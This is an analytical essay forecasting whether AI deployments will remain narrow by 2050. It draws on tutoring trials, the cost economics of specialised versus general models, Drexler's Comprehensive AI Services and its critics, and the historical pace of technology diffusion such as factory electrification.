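A better model may not make a better tutor. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between platforms or model versions, perhaps because the older models could already handle most coursework. If that continues, companies will compete on how they design the tutor, and many of those design choices are restrictions.

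### Pupils often avoid a tutor that withholds answers

In Tennessee, 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Chalkbeat reports that many pupils sent off-topic messages or tried to get Khanmigo to give them the answer.

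Pupils have also used other products much less than intended. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of another AI tutoring program, which pupils were supposed to use for two 30-minute sessions a week. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

The Turkish pupils had less choice because a teacher and another member of staff were in the room to stop them opening other websites. At home, a pupil who finds a restricted tutor annoying can open an unrestricted chatbot instead, as the ALEKS data suggest many do. A narrow product may teach better and still be used less than a general one, because most pupils want to finish their homework.

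### Does a good tutor need breadth?

A pupil who is stuck on a physics problem may have forgotten some algebra, may have misread the question or may be tired. A human tutor can deal with any of these, while a classic tutoring system can only set another physics problem. If good tutoring depends on this flexibility, narrow tutoring systems should lose to broad ones as the broad ones improve.

The university trial partly supports this objection. Li and colleagues counted 33 types of AI tool, including practice tutors, course guides and role-play sessions in which students questioned simulated people from a business. The average class used AI for three teaching purposes. Nobody could have affordably built so many kinds of tool by hand for 25 instructors.

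The tutors who supervised LearnLM mostly adjusted its pace and tone. Pace accounted for 44.3% of their changes, often because LearnLM kept asking thoughtful questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to leave. Tone accounted for another 19.5%. One tutor liked to greet pupils she had helped before, but LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions. A tutor could know all this about a pupil and still teach only maths.

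The restrictions that helped in these trials also limited how the tutor behaved more than which subjects it covered. A chatbot can explain algebra, photosynthesis and the causes of the First World War and still refuse to write a student's essay. For this forecast, a tutor that refuses to give answers does not count as narrow if users can still ask it about any subject.

GPT Tutor came close to qualifying as narrow, since each of its prompts was for a single maths problem. Tutor CoPilot qualifies more clearly because it only suggests replies to mistakes in maths. A course assistant that discusses anything a student raises probably does not qualify, even if it has strict rules about homework. Instructions also don't reliably restrict what a chatbot does. One instructor in the university trial rewrote a prompt several times, but the chatbot still gave away the answers to discussion questions.

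The models underlying tutoring software are rarely narrow. Google trained LearnLM specially for teaching but soon built its teaching abilities into the general Gemini models, and now advises anyone repeating the trial to use Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cost could favour narrower models. *TEAS* (2026) calculates that a budget of about 34 cents per student per year would not cover one half-hour chat with Gemini 3 Pro, and suggests training much smaller models on its outputs. But those smaller models would also start as general language models, so they might still write and calculate well enough to count as general-purpose.

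Education therefore offers weak evidence that narrow models will last, and mixed evidence that narrow products will. A school might well buy separate programs for phonics, maths and languages alongside one general assistant, so most of its deployments would count as narrow. That count would exclude any chatbot that pupils use at home, because the school didn't deploy it.

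## If general models exist, why would everyday systems stay specialised?

A company that builds a maths tutor on a general model pays to run the whole model each time a pupil sends a message, even if the pupil only wants help with fractions. A smaller model trained only on fractions would cost less to run, but the company would have to build it first. General models are also harder to test, because nobody can list everything a user might ask them to do. These are the main economic and engineering reasons to expect specialised AI to last, and both could apply even if general models keep improving.

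### When does a specialised model pay for itself?

Let F be the fixed cost of making a specialised model, including data, training and testing. If each call costs c_g with a general model and c_s with the specialised one, the specialised model pays for itself after

F ÷ (c_g − c_s) calls.

Suppose the specialised model's fixed cost, F, is $200,000, a call to the general model costs one cent, and a call to the specialised model costs a tenth of a cent. Each call to the specialised model saves 0.9 cents, so the company breaks even after about 22 million calls. If both per-call prices fall tenfold and F stays the same, the specialised model still costs a tenth as much per call, but the company needs about 222 million calls to break even.

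Some invented users show what these numbers mean in practice:

| User | Calls a day | Time to 22 million | Time to 222 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinic reading its own scans | 100 | About 600 years | About 6,000 years |
| A supplier to 1,000 such clinics | 100,000 | 7 months | 6 years |
| A factory camera checking one part a second | 86,400 | 8 months | 7 years |

The clinic could never justify making its own model, but its supplier could. As calls to general models get cheaper, a specialised model needs a bigger market to be worth making, so general models are more likely to take over rare jobs than common ones.

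F may fall too, and if it also fell tenfold, breaking even would again take 22 million calls. General models can already write much of the code and training data for a specialised model, which should lower F. But people still have to decide what counts as a right answer and check that the model gives it, and that work will probably get cheaper more slowly than computing does.

One cent a call is a realistic price for a leading model. According to ChangeRadar's *OpenAI*, a page that tracks the company's prices, GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $30 per million of output in August 2026. A call with 1,000 tokens of input and 167 of output would cost about a cent. The same call to GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller general model, would cost 0.15 cents. The specialised model in the example would save only 0.05 cents a call compared with GPT-5.4 mini, so it would take 400 million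 calls to pay for itself.

*A specialised model therefore competes mainly with the cheapest general model that is good enough.* In Business Standard's *Enterprises face a reckoning in their AI costs*, Andi Gutmans of Google Cloud says most of his customers don't need Gemini Pro because the cheaper Gemini Flash is so capable. He sells both, but independent tests can show something similar. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared the cost of twelve language models on medical questions. Accuracy rose by 22 percentage points as the price went from $0.05 to $0.27 per thousand questions, then by only 1.5 points over the next sevenfold increase in price. Most of the smaller models were still well short of human experts, though, so a buyer can't assume that any cheap model will be good enough.

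### Errors can matter more than price

The formula leaves out mistakes. Let e_g and e_s be the two models' error rates, and k the cost of putting an error right. The saving per call becomes

(c_g − c_s) + k(e_g − e_s).

If an error costs $1 to fix and the specialised model makes one fewer per hundred calls than the general model, it saves an extra cent a call and breaks even after about 10.5 million calls. If it makes one more per hundred, it never pays for itself. If both prices fall tenfold, the more accurate specialised model still breaks even after 18 million calls, because most of its advantage comes from accuracy. Cheaper computing therefore weakens the case for a specialised model much more when its only advantage is price than when it also makes fewer errors.

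Some specialised models outperform general ones at their task. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) compared small and large models on relation extraction, which means finding statements such as "this person works for that company" in a text. They fine-tuned an open model with half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on examples of the task. It averaged 0.83 out of 1 on their general-domain tests, while GPT-5.4 averaged 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.66. The fine-tuned model can run on a single consumer graphics card.

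Christou and Tsoumakas, who work at a Greek university and have no model to sell, make careful claims. The large models got brief instructions and no examples, so the result doesn't show how they would have done with better prompts or fine-tuning. An older kind of model, which can only choose from a fixed list of relations, also beat both large models. Training on the task apparently made the difference. It also made the older model narrow in the strict sense, since adding a relation to its list means retraining it.

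Published savings vary widely. At 10,000 queries a day, *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025) puts the annual cost at $8,400 for its small model and about $2.19 million for GPT-4o. At the same volume, *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026) reports saving $3,480 a month over GPT-4o. If F were $200,000, the first project would break even in about a month and the second in nearly five years. The gap comes from the cost per query, which the first paper's figures put at 60 cents for GPT-4o. The second project used only about 220 training examples, so its F was presumably far below $200,000.

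When a system makes few model calls, using a small model saves hardly any money. In *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026), 10,000 diagnostic cases a year cost $72 with the small model and $110 to $128 with two leading ones. The paper calls this difference "material", but it is only $38 to $56 a year.

### How long does a specialised model last?

A company has to recover F before the model goes out of date. When OpenAI retires a model, it also shuts down the versions that customers have fine-tuned. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and plans to shut it down in January 2027. A company that tuned it immediately would have 21 months to recover F, which in the first example would take about 35,000 calls a day.

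OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the company telling developers that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, so writing a good prompt is now "cheaper and faster". OpenAI has an interest in keeping customers on its standard models, but this is still evidence that many customers no longer needed tuned ones.

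Others continue to offer tuning, and anybody can tune an open-weight model (its weights are free to download) and keep it for as long as they like. Sawers reports that Laurie Voss, of the AI company Arize, thinks the industry has split between a few specialist firms that train models more than ever and most others, which adjust the prompts, tools and tests around a model they leave unchanged. Inc. Russia reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks agreed in November 2026 to pay $4.5 billion for Applied Compute, a start-up that helps businesses train their own models.

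General models also have fixed costs. Playtech.ro's *Companiile descoperă că schimbarea unui model AI nu se face cu un singur click* reports an October 2026 VentureBeat survey of people working on AI in companies with at least 100 employees. Of those whose company had replaced the model inside a working product, 70% said the change took at least several weeks of extra engineering. In 45% of cases, the product got worse, needed partial rebuilding or went back to the old model. A company that owns a stable specialised model can avoid some of this disruption.

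### Small models as parts of larger systems

The best-known argument for small models is *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, and the paper uses Nvidia's own small models and software as evidence. It also earns a great deal from large models, so it isn't obvious which conclusion would benefit the company most.

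An AI agent that handles refunds might call a language model to classify the complaint, extract the order number, look up the order and draft a reply. Long prompts confine a very broad model to each of these small jobs, and the agent's code needs the answer in one exact format. Belcak and colleagues argue that a small model tuned for the job could do the same. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion, and that tuning it takes only a few hours on a specialised chip.

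Their method for replacing the large model has six steps:

1. Record the agent's calls to the large model, with its answers.
2. Remove private information, and collect roughly 10,000 to 100,000 examples.
3. Group similar calls to find jobs that recur.
4. Choose a small model for each job.
5. Fine-tune it on the recorded examples.
6. Retrain periodically as the work changes.

*Exstill* (2026), a report on a chip for running models, cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that small models could take over 40–70% of the large-model calls in three open-source agent systems. They accept that large models would handle the other 30–60%, and recommend using both, with small models as the default. Businesses have begun to do something similar. Playtech.ro describes a marketing agent at Adobe in which a cheap model picks out the relevant information and a larger one does the rest.

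Under the test proposed for 2050, a product is narrow in model scope only if it runs entirely on narrow models. Such a mixture therefore doesn't qualify, even if only one call in fifty goes to a general model.

The objection that Belcak and colleagues take most seriously is that a specialised model may leave its chips idle too often. Suppose a company rents a chip for $2 an hour to run its own small model. At 100 calls an hour, each call costs two cents, twice as much as the general model in the first example. At 10,000 calls an hour, each costs a fiftieth of a cent. A large provider can keep its chips busy by pooling requests from thousands of customers, but a specialised model can use its chip only when there is work of its own kind. Belcak and colleagues consider the question unsettled. They also admit that the industry has invested so heavily in large shared models that small ones might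 lose out even if they were the better choice.

### Distillation and the ancestry of small models

Step 5 can use distillation, with the large model as "teacher" and the small one as "student". Suppose a shop wants to sort complaints. The teacher reads one and gives a 70% probability to "late delivery", 25% to "damaged goods" and 5% to "other". Training adjusts the student to reduce

loss = −Σ P_teacher(answer) × log P_student(answer)

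summed over the possible answers. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. A human label would only say "late delivery", whereas the teacher's probabilities also show that this complaint looks a little like one about damage. The student can therefore learn more from each example. If the teacher's owner doesn't reveal the probabilities, developers train the student on the teacher's written answers instead.

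The student copies the teacher's mistakes along with its skills, and it learns only from the inputs that developers choose to show it.

Developers rarely train the student from scratch. Christou and Tsoumakas's half-billion-parameter model, for example, was already a general language model before they tuned it. Most small specialised models of 2026 therefore began as general ones, and some also had a general model as their teacher. Developers can instead include specialist data in the original training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that mixing in 1–5% specialist data at that stage worked better than adding the same data at the end, in subjects ranging from music to mathematical proofs. This raises F but lets a smaller model do the job, so it suits organisations that make very many calls.

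Being small and being narrow are different things, although today they often go together. A half-billion-parameter text model would fail the proposed test for a general-purpose model, since it can't interpret images and doesn't write like a skilled adult. But small models are improving quickly. Belcak and colleagues report that one family with at most 1.7 billion parameters matched models of 70 billion from two years earlier on some skills. If that continues for even part of the time to 2050, a model small enough to run in a barcode scanner may also be able to write letters and do accounts. *The economic case is a good reason to expect small models in 2050, but a much weaker reason to expect narrow ones.*

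### Speed, privacy and working offline

Some buyers would choose a local model even if the general one were free. A reply from a distant data centre might take a fifth of a second, and a lorry at motorway speed travels about five metres in that time, so the braking software has to be on board. A camera in a mine may have no connection at all.

Privacy has a similar effect. Zoho's head for the Middle East and Africa said in Khaleej Times' *Why smaller AI models are gaining ground in enterprise software* (2026) that more businesses want models they can customise and host themselves, partly to keep control of their data. He sells business software, but the concern is real. Kulp's *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (2026) found that such models were still far from the norm in companies but more popular in heavily regulated industries. Running an open model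 on rented computers doesn't remove the risk. Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks AI, which hosts open models for customers such as Uber, disclosed two break-ins in autumn 2026 that exposed customers' data.

Equipment makers also have data that a remote general model lacks. In Mills (2026), *Bigger AI models aren't always better*, Shane Eleniak of Calix, a broadband technology company, compares choosing between general and specialised AI to hiring a mechanic. He suggests that a clever generalist with all the manuals may take longer to find the fault than someone trained on that type of car. This supports using a specialised *product* with the right data, whatever model it runs on.

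All of these are arguments for running AI close to where people use it. For now that means small models, because cheap devices have little memory and power. A more powerful device could keep the data just as private while running a general model.

### Does reliability favour specialised systems?

A job with several steps is less reliable than any one of them. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, and errors are independent, all 20 succeed

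0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of the time.

If each step succeeds or fails independently, a system that is 99% reliable per step completes a 20-step job about 82% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable completes it about 98% of the time. A system that seems nearly perfect in a demonstration can therefore fail almost one long job in five.

A chain of 20 specialised models with the same error rates would fail just as often, so the calculation alone doesn't favour specialised systems. They have the advantage only if they are more accurate at each step, or if their jobs are short enough for a person or ordinary software to check each result before the next job starts. An assistant that reads a scan, books the operation and writes to the patient has many more chances to go wrong than a program that only flags the scan.

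Short, fixed tasks are also easier to test. To be 95% confident that a system makes fewer than one error per thousand cases, a tester needs about 3,000 representative cases in a row without an error. That is feasible for one task, but for an assistant that does 500 kinds of task, the same assurance on each would take 1.5 million cases, and users would soon give it tasks outside those 500. The tester must also start again whenever the supplier changes the model.

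A test can be too small even when the task is narrow. The model in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* had to mark transcripts as "Pass" or "Fail" on one point. It scored 90.6% on 53 test cases by answering "Pass" every time, so it missed all five failures. The researchers found this quickly because there were only two possible answers. A similar flaw in a general assistant might go unnoticed for months.

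**Checking and recovery.** People who favour general models can reply that errors don't have to be final. Suppose a model notices nine in ten of its own errors and gets one more try at the step. Each step then succeeds

0.99 + (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 99.9% of the time

and the whole job of 20 steps succeeds 98% of the time. Checking has done as much as a tenfold cut in the error rate. A general model is better placed to do this when something unexpected happens, because it can look for another way to finish the job, while a specialised system can usually only stop and call for help.

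If the model detects only half of its errors, however, the job succeeds just 90% of the time. A model that misread an instruction may well misread it again when it checks its work. Some mistakes, such as sending a payment to the wrong account, can't be undone. The agents tested on *OSWorld 2.0* also spent little effort on finding and fixing their mistakes.

General models seem to be improving, although most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* reports the company's claim that the model can plan a messy job, use tools and check its own work. CFOtech Asia reports that OpenAI says the model scored 98.0% on Tau2-bench Telecom, a test of customer support for phone problems, without a prompt adjusted for the test. If independent tests confirm results like that, a general model would be reliable enough for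 many bounded jobs without special training. A buyer might then use a general model but still restrict the product to a few tasks so that it can be tested.

### Comprehensive AI Services

Specialised systems might remove the need for general AI, rather than just survive alongside it. K. Eric Drexler called this possibility Comprehensive AI Services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He was arguing against the common picture of advanced AI as a single mind with goals of its own.

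He began with the idea that people mostly want AI to do particular tasks. A service completes such a task with limited time and resources. Developing AI also consists of tasks, including collecting data, designing models, training them and testing the results, and developers can automate these one at a time. Eventually there would be services that make other services, so a request for something new would lead to a new system that did it.

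A warehouse that starts to handle frozen food might need software to predict when its freezers will fail. In the system Drexler describes, one AI service would collect the manager's requirements, others would gather temperature records and train a model, and another would test it. The manager would get software that only predicted freezer failures. It couldn't learn to plan routes, but she could order a route planner the same way.

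The whole collection could therefore do anything an AGI could, although no single part was an AGI. Drexler held that separating development from use had practical benefits. A translation program doesn't need the skills of an AI developer, and developers can test a stable, single-purpose product extensively before release. He also thought that an AI which rewrote itself would be harder to build and would add little value.

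Drexler predicted AI services with narrow jobs, but he explicitly allowed for broad knowledge behind them. His main example is translation, which turns one text into another and then stops. A superb translator might still draw on history, psychology, geophysics and engineering.

### Ngo and Shah on whether services would stay separate

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single system that surpassed humans at nearly everything. But he doubted that the services would stay separate. He argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified system.

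His first reason was that some work doesn't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, built up from conversations and reading, and revise it as he wrote. It is hard to say which service would hold that impression, or how that service would pass it to another one that writes essays.

Ngo also pointed out that people use the same mental abilities for most of their tasks. If many services need similar abilities, merging the services should be more efficient, especially if the merged system can pick up new tasks without retraining. The break-even formula shows how large this effect could be. Building 500 specialised models at $200,000 each would cost $100 million, while a general model that somebody else has already paid for can attempt all 500 tasks from written instructions.

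Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, published a summary of Drexler's report the same month. He found much of it plausible as an account of how AI would first develop, but noted that in deep learning, a single system trained on a whole task has tended to beat one built from separate parts. Ngo made the same point and broadly agreed with most of Shah's comments.

Later progress in language models supports Ngo and Shah's view of how developers build AI. In 2019, translation, summarising and programming usually needed separate models, and now one model does all three. This is weaker evidence about products, because companies still sell translation apps and coding assistants separately, even when the same model runs both.

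### Do tools turn into agents?

Drexler's services would mostly return a result and leave people to decide what to do with it. The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such an arrangement would not last. He uses "tool" for a system that gives advice or an answer for a person to act on, and "agent" for one that acts by itself.

Branwen's economic argument is that a person who approves the tool's suggestions slows it down and costs money, so a competitor who lets the software act will win. Suppose an employee on $30 an hour takes two minutes to approve each suggestion. That costs $1, a hundred times the price of the call to the general model in the first example. Companies would gain far more by removing the approval than by switching to a smaller model.

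He also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run or when to think for longer can learn more than one that only receives what people give it. Training by trial and error, which developers now use for most leading models, partly supports this.

Ngo expected something similar in management. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's advice or the way another carries it out, her company has little reason to keep her in the process. Separate services might then merge into one system that makes the decisions. An overseeing service that combined the others to do new tasks would also need a broad understanding of the world, even if the individual services did not.

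An agent can still be narrow. A driverless taxi acts without anyone's approval but only drives. So even if Branwen is right, the forecast that AI will be narrow could still be correct. But people who hand over a whole job usually hand over the small tasks around it too, and those require a broader system. OpenAI's Codex, for example, began as a tool for programmers. CFOtech Asia reports the company's claim that over 85% of its staff now use it every week, including people in finance, communications and marketing. OpenAI's finance team used it to review 24,771 tax forms. Staff at an AI company are hardly typical, but this kind of growth is what we would expect if the argument is right.

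The pressure to specialise will be weaker where mistakes are expensive. If a wrong decision costs $10,000, a $1 check is worth paying for if it prevents more than one such mistake in 10,000 cases. That will often be true of diagnosis, but not of answering questions about school lunches.

### Drexler's reassessment in 2023

After the release of GPT-4, Drexler reviewed his report and judged that its overall model of AI development fitted what had happened quite well. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, a single technology provided translation, summaries, programming and medical answers, and developers adapted it to each job with fine-tuning and prompts. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier.

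He conceded that language models had significantly weakened his argument that a unified AGI would be more complicated to build than a set of services, because they showed that one system could have very broad abilities. They also led him to think that general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and he now considered it likely that people would build them. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that such agents would be more valuable.

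Drexler expected the most versatile services to interpret what people wanted and coordinate other models to do it. Companies now call a version of this "orchestration". Business Standard describes software that separates planning from specialised work and sends each task to a suitable model, and reports that businesses are adopting it mainly to control costs. Users would find it hard to tell a good coordinator from a general assistant, as Drexler more or less acknowledged.

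### Would a sector run by such services count as narrow?

A hospital in 2050 might have 300 AI services, each limited to a single job. If staff open each one separately, the hospital has 300 deployments, all narrow in product scope. If staff use one assistant that accepts any request and passes it to these services, they have a single product that does almost anything. The forecast that AI will stay narrow would be right in the first case and wrong in the second, even though the 300 services could be identical in both.

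The speed of making new services also matters. Narrow AI, as defined here, cannot take on a new task until somebody rebuilds or retrains it. That limit matters much less if a nurse can describe what she needs and have a working service two minutes later than if rebuilding takes a team of engineers six months. In the nurse's case, each service is still narrow, but the assessor should count the system that creates services on request as part of the product, and the product as general.

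Many hospitals would probably fall somewhere in between, because a new service would need suitable data, tests and approval before anyone relied on it. If that took weeks, staff would work with a fixed set of tools from day to day, and it would be fair to call the hospital's AI narrow. The general ability to make new tools might then belong to a supplier, and a survey of hospital software would miss it.

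## How long would general systems take to replace the specialised ones?

If a general system became the better buy for every job in a hospital or factory tomorrow, most of the specialised equipment would still be in use five years later. Its owners have paid for it, trained their staff on it and arranged their work around it. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known argument that AI will spread slowly for reasons like these. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy slowly. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the change to take "decades, not months or years".

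### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into stages. In a June 2026 review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Paul Ohm illustrates them with law firms. Training a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that Narayanan and Kapoor split diffusion in two. People and firms first choose to use the product (adoption), and only later change their procedures, job descriptions and laws to suit it.

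Each stage has its own evidence and causes of delay. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, match invention with benchmarks, innovation with studies of whether a product helps people do their work, adoption with surveys, and the final stage with economic statistics. A record score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore evidence only about invention. A hospital may still have to wait for someone to build a product, for doctors to learn to use it, and for insurers to decide who pays when it is wrong.

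One cause of delay is the gap between capability and reliability. Suppose two assistants each complete 90% of a clerk's tasks correctly. One fails at every refund and nothing else, so the manager can give refunds to a person and leave the other tasks unchecked. The other fails at random, so someone has to check everything. A benchmark would give them the same score. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan which proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. METR's time horizons are further evidence of this gap, since they shrink sharply when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%.

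The delay is longest in safety-critical work, where mistakes can kill people. Adoption there lags decades behind what the technology can do, according to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*. Part of the reason is that a company needs millions of miles of driving to show that its driverless cars are safe, but it can collect most of them only on public roads, where safety concerns limit how many cars it may run. Narayanan's slides cite self-driving cars, which took decades, as an example of slow adoption holding back the technology itself. Medical devices face similar delays, as the FDA's list showed.

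### The ladder of generality

None of this implies that AI will stay narrow. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, treat generality as a spectrum. The less effort it takes to get a computer to do a new task, the more general it is. Special-purpose machines had to be rewired or rebuilt, while programmable computers needed only a new program. Language models that follow instructions, the latest step on their "ladder of generality", need only a sentence. Kapoor and Narayanan expect an unknown number of further steps before AI can do any economically valuable job as well as any person.

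Narrow AI, which needs rebuilding or retraining for each new task, is on the lower steps of the same ladder. Kapoor and Narayanan think technology has been climbing this ladder since the first computers, and they say AI researchers have been terrible at predicting when the next step will come.

Narayanan goes further in his slides and predicts that generative AI will mediate most knowledge work, much as the internet does now. In September 2025, AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter named after the essay, said that readers who had warmed to the argument after a disappointing OpenAI release might not quite understand it. The argument is that AI's effects will be slow *even if* capabilities keep improving quickly. A forecast that AI will still be specialised in 2050 therefore needs support from sources other than Narayanan and Kapoor.

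### Have chatbots spread faster than earlier technologies?

General-purpose AI has already spread very quickly, which is an argument against expecting it to replace specialised systems slowly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. A 2024 survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found that about 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, compared with about 20% for personal computers after three years.

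Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can now offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. The survey that found 40% of adults using generative AI also estimated that people used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI saves a quarter of that time, the assumption implied by Narayanan's figures, labour productivity rises by 0.125% to 0.875%.

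AI use among American doctors rose sharply between 2023 and 2024, mostly for tasks such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12%, according to the newsletter.

Two of their other replies have held up less well. They argued that ChatGPT's growth had slowed sharply once the curious early users had joined, because it took about another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. It now has over 900 million weekly users, so the slowdown was temporary. They also noted that fewer than 1% of users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after the first one came out. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which switches to such a model automatically, and by their own account use of these models rose dramatically. So a supplier can sometimes overcome users' habits with one change to the product, without retraining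 or persuading anyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made diffusion "slightly faster". People who bought a computer in the 1990s had years to get used to the idea while prices fell, but people now have to decide about each new AI feature as soon as they hear of it, and according to the newsletter they usually decide against it. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), by the historian who writes How to Think About Technology, also describes people as taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

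The leaders of AI companies also expect some delay. In remarks reported by Outlook India's *AI’s Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, distinguished between what a technology can do and how long its capabilities take to spread. He suggested that AI's economic impact could grow much larger even if the technology stopped improving. The disagreement is mostly about whether the delay will last a few years or several decades.

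### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

An AI system can help install itself, whereas earlier technologies such as the dynamo couldn't redesign the factories around them. It can read a hospital's old software, write the code that connects that software to a new system and answer the nurses' questions afterwards. If AI also improves itself, as some forecasters expect, it might remove obstacles to adoption faster than institutions can create them.

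The trading firm Citadel Securities disputes this. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes its argument that a technology which improves itself need not spread at the same accelerating pace. Narayanan and Kapoor argue similarly that the main bottlenecks lie outside the AI system, so better technical design cannot overcome them. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century. The drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious, and the delay has not been due to a lack of better software.

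An invented project shows how far this reply goes. A hospital needs 24 months to replace a specialised system: 12 for engineering, 6 for testing on its own patients, and 6 for approvals and training. If AI does the engineering ten times faster, the project takes

1.2 + 6 + 6 = 13.2 months.

That is a large saving, but far less than tenfold. Making the engineering a hundred times faster would save only about another month. To finish in much less than a year, the hospital would have to change how it tests and approves software. A school that subscribes to a tutoring website has very little testing or approval to do, so for schools the objection is stronger than the reply.

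Business software falls somewhere between the two. O'Reilly describes a future in which developers sit with a particular team and generate software for it on the spot. He expects the change to take decades, largely regardless of how fast AI improves, because companies would have to rethink what they buy and whom they buy it from. That timeline seems right for large companies with long contracts. It is less convincing for a new company with nothing to replace, which could work this way from the start and take customers from established companies.

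Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. Their view has changed little since. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) announced a research organisation to study these bottlenecks, and repeated that human and organisational change would limit the pace more than AI's capabilities would. Some critics accept this part of the argument. Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) asks whether AI is normal at all, but Kapoor and Narayanan report that he agrees with them that AI will affect jobs slowly and disagrees about its dangers.

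### What happened when factories electrified

People who expect slow diffusion usually cite the electrification of factories. A nineteenth-century factory had one large steam engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Leather belts ran from the shaft to each machine. The machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, and the whole shaft turned even if only one machine was working.

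Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. Early on, factory owners who bought electric motors often replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts, so they saved little. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter single-storey buildings. But that usually meant a new building, and the old one was often still good. The economic historian Paul David made this point in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which dates the surge in manufacturing productivity to the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations.

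Approximate figures from Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) show how slow this was. The last column adds the same number of years to 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

| Year | Years after the first station | Electric share of factory power | Same point for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 17 | Under 5% | 2039 |
| 1909 | 27 | About 25% | 2049 |
| 1919 | 37 | A little over 50% | 2059 |
| 1929 | 47 | About 80% | 2069 |

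If general AI spread exactly as electric power did, it would have about a quarter of the market in 2050, so most deployments would still be narrow. This is the best historical case for the forecast, and most of the forecast's supporters seem to underestimate it.

AI will probably spread faster than electricity did, because electricity needed generators, cables and new buildings, while most organisations already have the computers and internet connections that AI runs on. The estimate also depends on the starting date. Electric motors took about twenty years to go from under 5% of factory power to half. If general systems had a 5% share of a sector in 2026, the same pace would take them to half by about 2046.

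One episode is also weak evidence for a forecast. The economist Paul Krugman calls electrification a good choice of precedent but gives equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which did not depend on radical new technologies, and the boom from information technology, which ended disappointingly early. But he is writing about productivity growth, which can stall long after nearly everyone has bought the technology. The information technology boom faded, for example, while offices kept using computers.

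### Adoption in 2026

The most regular figures on business use come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys a large sample of firms every two weeks. The share that said they used AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. If the share kept rising by four points every eight months, it would reach half of all firms in early 2031 and 90% in late 2037. If it instead followed the S-shaped curve common to new technologies, it would reach those levels in late 2029 and late 2035. Two readings are too few to tell which path is more likely, but on either one, 90% of American firms would be using AI more than ten years before 2050.

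A firm counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its warehouse around AI or its owner asks a chatbot to write an advertisement once a week, and whether the AI is narrow or general. Use also varies widely between industries. In early 2024, when about 5% of firms overall used AI, Census Bureau researchers found that the share ranged from under 2% in construction to about 18% in the information sector, which includes publishing and software.

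Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. Companies may be adding agents without reorganising their work, much as factories once installed electric motors but kept their belts and shafts. Or many of the agents may not work very well. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

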